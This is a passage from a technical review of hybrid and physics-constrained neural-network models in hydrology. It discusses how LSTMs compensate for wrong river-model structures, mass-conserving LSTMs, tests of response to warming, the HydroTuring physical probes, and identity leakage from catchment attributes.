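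The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments. In 11 of the 671, all three hybrids had lower entropy than the plain LSTM, and in 8 the standard hybrid had the lowest. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that these river models generally made prediction harder for the network, and that the hybrids predicted well because the network compensated.

This conclusion is less secure than the one from artificial rivers. All the models fitted the artificial rivers equally well, but their accuracy differed on real rivers, so a difference in entropy need not reflect compensation alone. Entropy also depends on the scale of the hidden states. A network with hidden values half as large and output weights twice as large could produce nearly the same parameters, but its entropy would be 44 nats lower, which is more than the largest difference between the medians. Using the same number of hidden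 states does not rule this out, because the networks have different output layers and training may produce different scales.

### How the network rebuilt the wrong model

In catchment 73014, all the hybrids predicted flow about equally well, but the wrong one had the lowest entropy and the standard one had higher entropy than the plain LSTM. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted the stores and parameters over time to find out why.

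With constant parameters, the wrong model sent water through three stores in a row, which flattened the peaks too much. The network removed most of this effect. It adjusted k in the baseflow store, which kept the level there nearly constant, so the store no longer held water back. It also made the soil store's capacity follow the amount of water in it. Water above the capacity goes straight to the river, so new water passed through the soil almost at once. The capacity averaged 83.5 mm in the hybrid, compared with 398.6 mm in the wrong model alone. The resulting model behaved roughly like a single store with some delay.

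The network also altered the standard model, leaving the baseflow store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The standard model alone was already accurate in this catchment, and the hybrid predicted much the same flow. Someone comparing only the two flow curves would have concluded that the hybrid followed SHM's assumptions.

Such changes also affect what happens when a person corrects a store. Suppose a measurement correctly shows that the soil in the wrong hybrid should hold 10 mm more water. The network calculates the soil's capacity only from the weather and catchment attributes, so it wouldn't raise the capacity in response. If the store was already full, the extra 10 mm would run into the river at once, and the model would predict a false rise in flow. None of these studies tried such a correction.

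Low entropy can therefore mean either that the structure was right or that the network could easily turn it into something else. The wrong model had more stores than the single-store model, so the network had more ways to reshape it, which may be why its entropy was lower in most catchments. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues recommend looking at the parameters too. When entropy is low, steady parameters suggest a plausible structure, while parameters that track the stores or cancel delays suggest that the network has overwritten it.

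They also tested a looser combination, in which an LSTM receives the river model's output as an extra input and makes the final prediction. Output from the wrong model reduced the network's entropy in close to 80% of catchments, while output from the other two generally made little difference. The LSTM can use any regularity in its inputs, so an input can help for reasons unrelated to its physical meaning.

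### What the reviewers disputed

In the open review of *When physics gets in the way*, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang objected that the comparison treated the river model as an aid to the network, when modellers usually add a network to improve a river model. Seen that way, the hybrid is a success, because it raised the standard model's NSE from 0.76 to 0.84. In their *Author's response* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues accepted that the hybrid can be described as either a river model with changing parameters or a constrained LSTM. They maintained that the network leads the prediction, and cited catchment 73014. The choice of description matters mainly for judging accuracy, since it doesn't change what happened to the stores.

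Blougouras and Jiang also questioned judging the models only by river flow. Many modellers would value physical structure even if it didn't improve predictions, because it helps them study evaporation, soil moisture and other processes. The reply was that the structure helps only if it remains intact after training. If the network has overwritten it, modellers can no longer rely on the names of the stores to interpret them.

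A second, anonymous reviewer asked how soil moisture could come out right if the model ignored the physics, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues answered by pointing to the wrong hybrid's correlation of 0.85. They conceded that nobody yet knows how to design informative checks of this kind. Their example suggests that a useful check must at least be one the wrong model fails. The reviewer suggested testing whether a wrong structure could still fit the flow if training also required correct evaporation, snow and soil moisture. This would be a harder test, but they left it for later work.

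The same reviewer made a more damaging point, that entropy measures variability, not correctness. Parameters may need to vary because the data are noisy or because the catchment is variable. A model that omits a real process might also have lower entropy than one that includes it. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues answered that they compare each hybrid with a plain LSTM in the same catchment, so both use the same data. This comparison accounts for noise that affects both models equally. But biased rainfall records are a greater problem for a model that must conserve water, and could raise its entropy even if its water stores were correct.

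Finally, the reviewer argued that letting every parameter change daily gives the network too much freedom, and proposed varying only β. In the published article's test of this, the restricted hybrid was only slightly more accurate than the standard model with constant parameters, and its network had much higher entropy than when all eight parameters could vary. Restricting the network thus limited its ability to compensate, but also removed most of the gain in accuracy.

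### Floods larger than any in training

Structure could still help outside the range of the training data, where a network has no examples to learn from. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this on 531 catchments in the United States. They trained their models only on years without a flood of the size expected once in five years, and tested them on years that had one. Their hybrid was more restricted than the British one. It averaged 16 copies of HBV, each with 11 constant parameters and 2 that changed daily.

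Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. For floods expected less than once in 25 years, the errors of the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than those of networks trained from different random starting points. For floods expected less than once a century, errors were close to 60% for every model.

The structure did make a difference for the highest flows. An LSTM's final layer takes a weighted sum of hidden values that cannot exceed 1, so the flow it can predict has a maximum, whatever the rainfall, which here was 83.9 mm per day. HBV's stores have no upper limit, and the hybrid predicted higher peaks. It did better than the LSTM in a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, where the largest floods often exceeded the LSTM's limit. Leaving big floods out of the training data had lowered that limit, so the problem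 would be smaller in normal use.

HBV's assumptions also caused errors. HBV has no direct path from heavy rain to the river, which probably explains why the hybrid was less accurate than the LSTM in the dry central United States. During intense storms, β reached the edge of its allowed range, so the network could not compensate further. The study had no control model with deliberately wrong hydrology. Even a model with its water stores in the wrong order would have no upper limit on its flow, so the hybrid's advantage on extreme peaks is not evidence that HBV describes those catchments correctly.

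### Stores with learned gates

The British hybrids had two memories. The stores remembered water, while the LSTM kept its own unnamed record of the past weather and could use it to override them. Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation*, presented a design without the second memory. It has five stores, for water and snow held on plants, snow on the ground, upper soil and groundwater. Each follows the same basic rule:

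X(tomorrow) = X(today) + inflow − G_out × X(today) − G_loss × X(today)

X is the water in the store. The gates G_out and G_loss are the fractions that flow onward and evaporate, and together with the fraction that stays they add up to 1. Each gate is a small learned function of named quantities. The snowmelt gate, for example, is

G_melt = σ(a × temperature + b × sunlight − c)

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training sets a, b and c for each catchment, and they then stay fixed. The same temperature and sunlight always melt the same fraction of the snow, and anyone can plot the relationship. Information about earlier weather can reach the prediction only through the five named stores.

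Jawad and colleagues trained the model separately for 50 catchments in the United States. The learned gates looked plausible. In the three snow-dominated catchments they plotted, the snowmelt gate opened steeply between 0 and 5 °C, and groundwater drained at roughly a tenth of the rate of the upper soil. Although the model was not trained on snow data, its snow stores matched the general timing and amount of snow in independent estimates for five catchments, but were less accurate about peaks and melting in the two dry catchments.

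Snow depends closely on temperature and precipitation, so this agreement alone would be open to the same doubt as the soil-moisture check. Jawad and colleagues also tested the model by removing stores and retraining it. Without a snow store, predictions became much worse in snow-dominated catchments. A version without groundwater or plant storage predicted almost no flow for long periods in dry years. The gated model's predictions depend on its stores in a way that the British hybrids' did not, since replacing nearly all of the hybrids' stores with one had not reduced accuracy. The study doesn't include a version with the stores in the wrong order, which would test their meaning more directly.

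It is still unclear how much using the gated model reduces accuracy. It did better than an LSTM in snow-dominated, dry and slowly responding catchments, and slightly worse where flow mainly reflects the last day's rain. But these LSTMs had only five memory cells and trained on one catchment each, while the British LSTM had 64 and trained on hundreds of catchments together. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the LSTMs less accurate. They also trained every model from ten random starting points and kept the best run, judged partly on the years reserved for evaluation, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

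Jawad and colleagues tried four ways of calculating evaporation. The version based on the Penman–Monteith equation, a standard formula from physics, gave the worst flow predictions in every type of catchment. A small neural network performed best overall, with the largest gain in dry regions. They judged the versions only by their flow predictions, so the network may have learned how evaporation works or may be correcting errors elsewhere in the model.

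## River-flow models that must conserve water

The British hybrids and the gated five-store model both conserved water, but they also added many other assumptions. To isolate the effect of conservation, researchers took an ordinary LSTM and added almost nothing except a conservation constraint. Water entering a catchment must either leave it or stay there, but a model can apply this law only to the rain that gauges recorded, which may differ from the rain that fell. Enforcing the law exactly can therefore make predictions worse.

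### Memory cells that hold water

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, rebuilt the LSTM so that its memory cells hold amounts of water instead of abstract numbers. If c lists the water in each cell and x is the day's rain, the network computes

m = R × c + i × x

outflow = o × m

c(tomorrow) = (1 − o) × m

The input gate i splits the rain among the cells in fractions that add up to 1. The matrix R moves water between cells, and each of its columns also adds up to 1, so no water appears or disappears. The output gate o releases a fraction of each cell. Temperature, sunlight, vapour pressure and 27 catchment attributes can change the gates but can't add water.

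For example, suppose two cells hold 60 and 40 mm of water, and R moves a tenth of the first cell's water to the second, leaving 54 and 46 mm. If 10 mm of rain splits 7 to 3, the cells then hold 61 and 49 mm. Output gates of 0.1 and 0.2 release 6.1 and 9.8 mm, leaving 94.1 mm in the cells. The released and remaining water add up to 110 mm, which equals the initial 100 mm plus the rain.

Much of the rain that falls in a catchment never reaches the river. River models of this kind therefore reserve one or more "trash cells", whose water doesn't count as flow. These cells account for evaporation, seepage to deep groundwater and any other loss.

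In 447 US catchments, the mass-conserving LSTM had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.744, compared with 0.763 for the plain LSTM and 0.676 for the best conventional model. It underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the plain LSTM. In a small test on five catchments, Hoedt and colleagues let one part of the network at a time gain or lose water. Accuracy fell each time, and it fell most when the redistribution matrix R no longer conserved water.

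The cells have a physical unit but no names. In one catchment, the sum of four cells had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the output of a standard snow model, although the network had no snow data. But someone had to find this information afterwards, as with the soil-moisture probe. Hoedt and colleagues suggest using measurements of soil moisture or groundwater to tie a cell to a particular quantity, which would give it a name from the start.

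### Biased rainfall and a correct law

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that having to conserve water might handicap a model when rainfall and flow records don't balance, and that this could explain why deep learning outperforms conventional models. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using two rainfall datasets for the same US catchments, Daymet and NLDAS. The datasets differ in their long-term totals, and Daymet tends to show more rain in the east.

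They trained a plain LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on nine years of pooled data from 531 catchments. For comparison, they calibrated SAC-SMA, a conventional model that conserves water, separately for each catchment. The table gives results for ten other years in 530 catchments. Mutual information is calculated between predicted and observed flow, with all catchments pooled.

| Model | Median NSE, Daymet | Median NSE, NLDAS | Mutual information, Daymet | Mutual information, NLDAS |
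|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAC-SMA | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 NSE gap between the plain LSTM and SAC-SMA with Daymet, and for none of the gap with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation does harm accuracy, as Beven argued, but that this explains only a small part of deep learning's advantage. Measured by mutual information, conservation accounts for about two-fifths of the gap with either dataset. Even that may be too high, because the two LSTMs also differ in other ways, such as their number of memory cells. The rest of the gap comes from SAC-SMA's particular stores and equations. The process-based model in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* shows that physical models can avoid this loss of accuracy.

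SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. Yet both LSTMs were more accurate with Daymet than with NLDAS, so they had learned to compensate for Daymet's bias. The bias varies by region, and the catchment attributes may have helped the networks correct for it where needed.

The mass-conserving LSTM can compensate for surplus rain by sending it to the trash cell, but it can't create water that the gauges missed. The bias in Daymet therefore probably tested the easier case. Under-recorded rain is harder to handle. Suppose that in one year 1,000 mm of rain falls, half evaporates, half reaches the river, and storage does not change. The gauges miss 10% of the rain and record 900 mm.

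| | Real catchment | Conserving model with correct evaporation | Conserving model with correct flow | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm) | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Evaporation (mm) | 500 | 500 | 400 | no output |
| River flow (mm) | 500 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

If the model gets evaporation right, a 10% error in rain becomes a 20% error in flow. The effect is greater in dry places. If 850 mm evaporated and 150 mm reached the river, a model given 10% too little rain would predict a flow of 50 mm, which is two-thirds too low.

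Training on river flow favours the model that predicts flow correctly but puts evaporation 20% too low, at 400 mm instead of 500 mm. Its water budget balances exactly, so it passes a conservation check. But its evaporation value now also corrects for precipitation the gauges missed, which is a form of representation leakage. If a person changes the value to the true 500 mm, the predicted flow falls to 400 mm and becomes less accurate. If more water reached the river than the 900 mm the gauges measured, no evaporation value could make the predicted flow correct.

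The unconstrained network avoids this problem because it can learn that 900 mm of recorded rain produces 500 mm of flow. That works only while the gauges keep making the same error. If better gauges recorded all 1,000 mm, a network that had learned this ratio would predict about 556 mm of flow.

### Responses to warmer weather

It is hard to tell from past records whether a model has learned how a river responds to the weather or a correlation that happens to fit. Researchers therefore change a trained model's inputs and check whether its predictions change sensibly.

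Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, trained an LSTM on the snowy Ishikari River basin in Japan, where it reached an NSE of 0.80 in the test years. When they gave it a year with no rain or snow, it still predicted a spring peak of 558 cubic metres per second, about half the usual spring flow. The network had partly learned to predict higher flow whenever spring temperatures rose, even with no snow to melt. But a year without precipitation is far outside the training data, so smaller changes make a fairer test.

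*Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2022) tested river-flow models with higher temperatures and unchanged precipitation. Under these conditions, more water should evaporate and annual flow should fall, but an LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted that flow would rise. A network trained on more than 500 catchments did so less often.

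In a later study, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) examined the size of the predicted change in flow for 212 catchments around the Great Lakes. They used two formulas for potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited. The Hamon formula depends on temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor formula depends mainly on available energy. The two give similar results for the past, but Hamon exaggerates the effect of warming. A model that represents evaporation correctly should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon.

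With 4 °C of warming, three conventional models predicted median declines in flow of 17–25% using the Hamon formula for potential evaporation and 6–9% using the Priestley–Taylor formula. The plain LSTM predicted a decline of about 20% with either formula. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, without potential evaporation as an input, predicted a decline of 25%.

The national network's error probably comes from differences between places. Among US catchments with nearly equal rainfall, those that are 4 °C warmer have about 20% less flow, but they also receive about 9% more sunlight. The network seems to treat the combined effect as the effect of temperature alone, so its prediction resembles the result of moving a catchment south rather than warming it in place.

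Conserving water did not solve the problem. The mass-conserving LSTM also responded in much the same way to both formulas, because nothing tied its trash cell to evaporation. On some days the cell received two to five times as much water as a satellite-based estimate of evaporation. Wi and Steinschneider added one rule, that any water in the trash cell above potential evaporation returns to the river:

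flow = water released by the other cells + max(0, trash-cell water − potential evaporation)

This version responded to warming much like the conventional models and still predicted flow better than they did in catchments absent from the training data. Its agreement with the satellite-based evaporation estimate also improved, from a Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0.53–0.57 to nearly 0.8. This score combines correlation, variability and average bias, and 1 is perfect. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the satellite-based estimate also uses the Priestley–Taylor formula. The rule would be wrong where much water leaves through deep groundwater or human withdrawals.

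When Wi and Steinschneider also updated catchment attributes such as average temperature and aridity to match the warmer climate, each of the three networks predicted unrealistic increases in flow in 15–40% of catchments.

*Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method for such tests. Experts change the inputs in a way whose effect they know, at least in direction, and check whether the model's response matches. Reichert and colleagues tested 10% more precipitation and 1 °C of warming in catchments where every model had fitted past flow well. The LSTMs' responses still sometimes differed from expectations, and even the direction could depend on the training data. Models that passed also predicted changes of different sizes. There are no observations of the changed conditions, so the tests depend on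 expert judgement, which may itself be wrong if every model fails in the same way.

### Adding more processes

Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, started with a single store that conserves water, closely related to those in the gated model, and added hydrological processes one at a time. The simplest version had a soil store of limited capacity. Later versions added drainage that depends on moisture, space between soil particles, a limit on how fast rain can soak in, and a water table.

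Across 15 US catchments, the median score (a rescaled Kling–Gupta efficiency on which 1 is perfect) rose from about 0.62 to 0.77, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM trained separately on each catchment. Each step also made the model more flexible, and the study had no nonsense control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correct hydrology.

Farmani and colleagues also tried letting water drain out through the bottom of the soil. This raised the simplest model's score to about 0.73 but left the most detailed model's at 0.77. The change improved accuracy in dry and snowy catchments but reduced it in rainy ones. The gains could come from representing real deep drainage, or from giving surplus water another way out, as the trash cell does, and river-flow data alone can't show which explanation is right.

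### The 37 probes of HydroTuring

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, built a shared set of tests from ideas like these. Each test, or probe, runs a model on artificial weather and checks one physical requirement. The model runs in a sealed container and has no access to the pass marks. The 37 probes cover three conservation laws:

- **Mass (24 probes).** Rain must equal evaporation, flow and changes in storage, to within 5% of the rain over ten years. Other probes check that a storm changes nothing before it falls, that warmer air reduces flow, that hourly and daily versions of the same weather give similar totals, and that water taken for irrigation disappears from the budget.
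- **Energy (7 probes).** The heat used for evaporation must match the amount of water that evaporates, for example, and melting snow must absorb the right amount of heat.
- **Momentum (6 probes).** These check conditions such as whether the water level rises with flow and whether flood peaks take longer to arrive in larger catchments.

Li and colleagues tested the probes on 18 physically exact models and 59 deliberately broken ones. One broken model has a hidden 15% water loss but still has an NSE of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for an exact model. Another passes the balance check by setting its storage to whatever value balances the budget, but it fails a separate check because its storage goes outside the possible range.

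They then tested 32 models, including three exact references. Seven machine-learning models passed 74% of the probes that could be scored, and 22 process-based models passed 76%. None broke the long-term water balance, but many had impossible values within a balanced budget. The process-based model HYPE, for instance, put 363 mm of water in soil that could hold 320 mm. When a probe removed 380 mm for irrigation over ten years, 20 of 27 models showed no change in any part of the budget.

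Five versions of a mass-conserving network, saved at different points in training, balanced their water to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed two to six other probes. In one version, doubling a storm increased flow by 1.17 times the added rain. That response is implausible, although it need not violate conservation, because the extra water can come from storage. A hybrid built on HBV passed the three balance probes that applied to it and failed six others. When the same precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, its flow changed by 34.8% of the rain, above the 5% limit.

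The plain LSTM came from the family of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. It outputs only flow, so it could not be scored on 24 of the 37 probes, which required other outputs such as evaporation, storage or heat. Two more probes did not fit its inputs or time step. It passed 5 of the remaining 11. For example, it did not respond to storms before they happened, and it predicted more flow from a wet catchment than from a dry one.

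Its six failures included serious errors in extreme conditions. When the largest storm grew to as much as ten times its original size, only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain (7%) reached the river, compared with at least 56% in an exact model. After two years without rain, the predicted flow was still about 0.3 mm a day and not declining. The failure on hourly data is less informative, because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treats hourly rates as daily amounts.

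These results apply to the network as Li and colleagues ran it, with an artificial catchment and substitutes for some inputs. The researchers acknowledge that a failure may reflect unfamiliar conditions as well as bad physics.

### Which checks a model's outputs allow

A model's named outputs determine which of its errors people can find. HYPE's error was detectable because the model outputs soil water, which could be compared with the soil's capacity. The LSTM might have a similar error, but it has no soil-moisture output to check. Missing outputs or incompatible inputs prevented scoring in 49% of all model-probe combinations, and in 84% of those for energy.

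A pass rate can therefore favor models that provide fewer outputs. Four models could be scored on only one to three probes, and three of them passed every probe they were scored on. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both the number of probes scored and the number passed. To compare models fairly, an agency could also specify the outputs that every model must provide.

Named outputs still need independent checks. HydroTuring tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and respond sensibly, so a model could in principle pass by reporting an invented water store that it doesn't use to predict flow. Running the same case twice with one change makes this harder, because the invented store must also respond correctly. Consistent outputs can also be wrong, as in the budget with under-recorded rain, where only a separate measurement of evaporation would reveal the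 error.

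## Catchment attributes compared with random numbers

All the expert content of a plain LSTM for river flow is in its inputs, which are the daily weather and a fixed list of attributes of each catchment, such as slope, soil depth and forest cover. The network has no named water stores and no conservation law. Modellers usually train one network on hundreds of catchments, because their combined records contain many more storms and droughts than any single river's record. But the same rain can cause a quick flood in a steep catchment with thin soil and a slow rise in a flat one with deep soil. A network that received only the weather would predict the same flow for both, so modellers add the attributes.

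*AIFL* (2026), a global river-forecasting model, uses 203 catchment attributes, including climate averages, population density and the local time zone. The time zone helps the network line up weather and flow records whose days begin at different hours, but it has no hydrological meaning.

Modellers hope the network will learn how catchment attributes affect flow, so that it can predict flow in rivers without gauges. The risk is identity leakage, in which the network uses the attributes only as labels for individual catchments. The early study *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks* (2019) left average climate out of the inputs, partly because including it would increase the risk of overfitting.

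### The entity-aware LSTM

*Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* introduced a network designed to learn from the attributes, the entity-aware LSTM. The memory cells of any LSTM change from day to day according to

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g

Here g is the new information, f is the fraction of the old memory that stays, and i, the input gate, is the fraction of the new information that enters. An ordinary LSTM recalculates i every day. The entity-aware LSTM calculates it once for each catchment, from the attributes alone:

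i = σ(W × attributes + b)

Training determines W and b, and σ again keeps each result between 0 and 1. If a cell's gate is 0.9 in one catchment and 0.1 in another, the same new information changes that cell nine times as much in the first catchment. Each catchment therefore uses its own part of the network, and researchers can read and compare the gate values.

The usual alternative repeats the attributes alongside each day's weather, which predicts flow better but doesn't allow this kind of inspection. *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) reports that researchers rarely used the entity-aware LSTM again, but now call any model that combines attributes with weather "entity-aware", assuming that it tells catchments apart in a physically meaningful way.

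The gate equation also works if each catchment's attributes are replaced with a list of random numbers, and training could still give each catchment its own pattern of gates. Distinct patterns are therefore not evidence that the network has learned any hydrology.

### Why the choice of test catchments matters

Suppose that catchments A, B and C each receive 1,000 mm of rain a year, and that their flow depends only on how much clay is in the soil. Three models are trained on A and B but not C. The first receives each catchment's clay content, the second receives a random number for each catchment, and both fit a straight line through A and B. The third receives neither and predicts the average flow of A and B.

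| Catchment | Clay | Random code | True flow (mm) | Predicted from clay | Predicted from code | Predicted from neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in training) | 20% | 7 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| B (in training) | 60% | 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| C (held out) | 30% | 9 | 350 | 350 | 220 | 400 |

Clay and the random code would both score perfectly in a test on new years in A and B. Only a test on C would distinguish them, because the code contains no information about C. Relying on the code there gives an error of 130 mm, compared with 50 mm for the model that has neither input.

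A neural network that receives the clay content does not have to learn the straight line. It could be just as accurate on A and B by storing 300 mm for 20% clay and 500 mm for 60%, and predicting arbitrary values in between. If a random code does equally well on A and B, recognising the catchment is enough to reach that accuracy, but the model with real attributes may work differently.

### Replacing attributes with random numbers

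*Regionalization in a Global Hydrologic Deep Learning Model* (2022) replaced the physical descriptors of US river catchments with a random vector for each catchment. A deep-learning model predicted flow about as well with the random vectors as with the descriptors, across different amounts of training data and different kinds of network. This result applies to gauged catchments, whose flow records were available for training, so it corresponds to A and B in the table.

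Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, also tested unseen locations. They predicted weekly groundwater levels in 108 German wells from the preceding year's weather, adding one of three kinds of fixed input:

- 18 environmental attributes, such as soil type, land cover and distance to the nearest stream
- 9 statistics of the well's own past levels, such as the strength of its yearly cycle
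- 9 or 18 random whole numbers from 0 to 9

Nine random digits allow a billion different codes, so the chance that any of the 108 wells share one is about 6 in a million. Heudorfer and colleagues tested familiar wells on data from 2012 to 2015, after the training years. For unseen wells, they left about a tenth of the wells out of training at a time and tested on those. The table gives the NSE, summarised over ten training runs.

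| Input added to the weather | Familiar wells | Unseen wells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.821 | 0.675 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.822 | 0.677 |
| 9 statistics of past levels | 0.823 | 0.691 |
| 9 random numbers | 0.814 | 0.682 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.733 |

In familiar wells, every set of numbers improved predictions, including the random ones. The benefit was largest in wells that behaved unusually. In one of these, all the models with fixed inputs scored above 0.8, while the model with weather alone scored 0.17. In unseen wells, every set of numbers made predictions worse than using none, and the real attributes did no better than random ones. That lack of advantage is much stronger evidence of identity leakage than the scores for familiar wells.

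The environmental maps may have represented underground conditions poorly, but this can explain at most part of the result, because the statistics of past levels came from measurements in the wells themselves and raised the score for unseen wells by only 0.009 compared with random numbers. The small number of wells may have made general patterns hard to learn. The 2025 river study also cites the design of the groundwater network, which processed attributes and weather in separate branches, as a cause.

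### Evidence that attributes help in unseen catchments

With more data, a random-number test gave a different result. *Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model* (Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,044 catchments in eight countries. The network turns 26 descriptors into four coefficients of a simple equation for annual flow. Three coefficients set how flow responds to yearly changes in precipitation, potential evaporation and the timing of the two, and one scales the long-term average flow.

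Replacing the descriptors with random vectors reduced accuracy only slightly in tests on other years in familiar catchments, but it made predictions much worse in unseen ones. There, the network gave nearly the same coefficients everywhere because it had no information about how the new catchments differed. Even with real descriptors, the model predicted year-to-year changes in unseen catchments well but often misjudged their average flow.

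The network may learn to use descriptors both as labels and as physical information, with only the physical information helping in a new catchment. This is more likely than Degenne and colleagues' conclusion that the model uses descriptors as labels in one test and as physical information in the other, because training doesn't depend on which test will follow. They also suggest that their hybrid depends on real descriptors more than an LSTM does, in contrast to the 2022 result. The two studies don't conflict, because the 2022 result concerned familiar catchments, where the hybrid also did nearly as well with random vectors.

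For LSTMs, the main evidence comes from 531 US catchments. Heudorfer and colleagues compared three models. One received 27 standard attributes, one received only weather, and one received 30 weather statistics, which were the averages and standard deviations of its own daily inputs. They trained the models on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested them on the preceding decade. To test the models on unseen catchments, they left out a fifth of the catchments at a time.

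In familiar catchments, the model with attributes reached a median NSE of 0.797, matching an established benchmark. In unseen catchments, scores ranged from 0.639 without fixed inputs to 0.690 with the standard attributes. The model without fixed inputs scored about the same in both tests, so roughly a third of the attributes' benefit carried over to unseen catchments. The model with weather statistics scored nearly as well as the one with attributes in both tests, which suggests that much of the useful information in the attributes is about climate.

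This study didn't use random vectors, so its conclusion that the attributes acted as identifiers is an inference from the loss of accuracy. The preprint was titled *Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Have Not Yet Achieved Entity Awareness*, but the published version has a question as its title and reports "at least some degree of entity awareness".

Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Better data or better architecture?*, then compared more kinds of fixed input in the same 531 catchments, testing only on unseen ones:

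| Fixed inputs | Median NSE in unseen catchments |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
| Coordinates | 0.664 |
| Satellite measurements of reflected light | 0.668 |
| Weather statistics | 0.673 |
| Elevation and catchment area | 0.678 |
| 27 standard attributes | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth with elevation, area, weather statistics and coordinates | 0.718 |

The standard attributes raised the score by 0.062. The 2025 article called a gain of about this size marginal, but the 2026 preprint calls an improvement of 0.026 respectable for unseen catchments. By the preprint's standard, the attributes are useful.

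Coordinates alone provided about half as much benefit, even though they don't describe any hydrological property. If the held-out catchments were scattered among the training ones, as is usual, the network could use coordinates to predict that a new river will behave like its neighbours. Leaving out individual catchments prevents a model from reproducing their memorised records, but the model can still identify the region, so leaving out whole regions is a stricter test.

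The AlphaEarth embeddings were the most accurate inputs but also the hardest to interpret. They are 64 unnamed numbers that a neural network produced by compressing satellite images and other data. On their own they were not significantly better than the standard attributes, and with the additional inputs they were better only at the 90% confidence level. Heudorfer and colleagues recommend keeping the named attributes, because people need them to work out what a model has learned.

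Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of descriptors matters mainly in catchments the model has not seen. In catchments it had seen, AlphaEarth embeddings gave a median NSE of 0.779 and traditional attributes 0.781. Across 3,434 catchments worldwide, adding embeddings to the attributes raised the score in unseen catchments from 0.683 to 0.720.

### What importance scores measure

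Researchers often score the importance of each input to try to find out what a model has learned. In permutation importance, they shuffle one input's values in the test data and measure how much the error rises. A large rise shows that the model's predictions depend on that input, but not why. The model can use soil type to recognise individual wells, so shuffling it can raise the error even if the model has learned nothing about soil.

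In their groundwater study, Heudorfer and colleagues found that random numbers had about the same importance as environmental attributes. Land cover ranked highest among the attributes, which sounds plausible because plants affect how much water reaches the ground. Without the random numbers for comparison, a reader could easily mistake that ranking for evidence that the model had learned about land cover.

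A low importance score is also ambiguous. In the groundwater model, every weather input was far more important than any single attribute. But shuffling one attribute leaves 17 others that can still identify the well, whereas training the model without any attributes lowered its score in familiar wells from 0.821 to 0.735. Soil and geology also rank low in studies of river models, possibly because the maps are inaccurate, other attributes contain the same information, or the network failed to learn how to use the soil and geology data.

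Researchers can learn more by changing an input and checking the response, as in the tests with warmer weather. Heudorfer and colleagues did this with forest cover, which normally reduces river flow because trees use water. In 63 catchments absent from training, they halved the forest fraction and reduced leaf area and green cover by 18%, without retraining the model. Predicted flow rose by 6.9% overall, as expected, but fell in 43% of the catchments. A review of field experiments had found no decreases in flow when forest cover was reduced. Only two of the five training runs individually showed a significant increase.

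Identity leakage could explain the wrong responses, because changing part of a code can make one catchment resemble another. The network may also have learned a real but misleading pattern. Forests tend to grow where rain is plentiful, so catchments with more forest can have more flow, even though cutting trees in any one of them would increase its flow.

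## Climate models and the choice of humidity and temperature inputs

Like river modellers testing responses to warming, climate modellers who use neural networks want to predict conditions that nobody has observed. Networks predicted a warmer climate much better when they received relative humidity, which measures the vapour in the air as a fraction of the most it could hold. But when networks received the humidity of the upper air, which also sounds like a sensible input, some simulations broke down within days.

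### Offline and coupled tests

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically 25 to 200 km wide, with a few dozen levels each. It calculates the large-scale winds from the laws of physics. Clouds and convection (the rising of warm, moist air, as in a thunderstorm) are too small for this grid, so a separate scheme, called a parameterization, estimates how they heat and moisten each column. These schemes, which experts usually design and tune by hand, are a major source of uncertainty in projections of warming.

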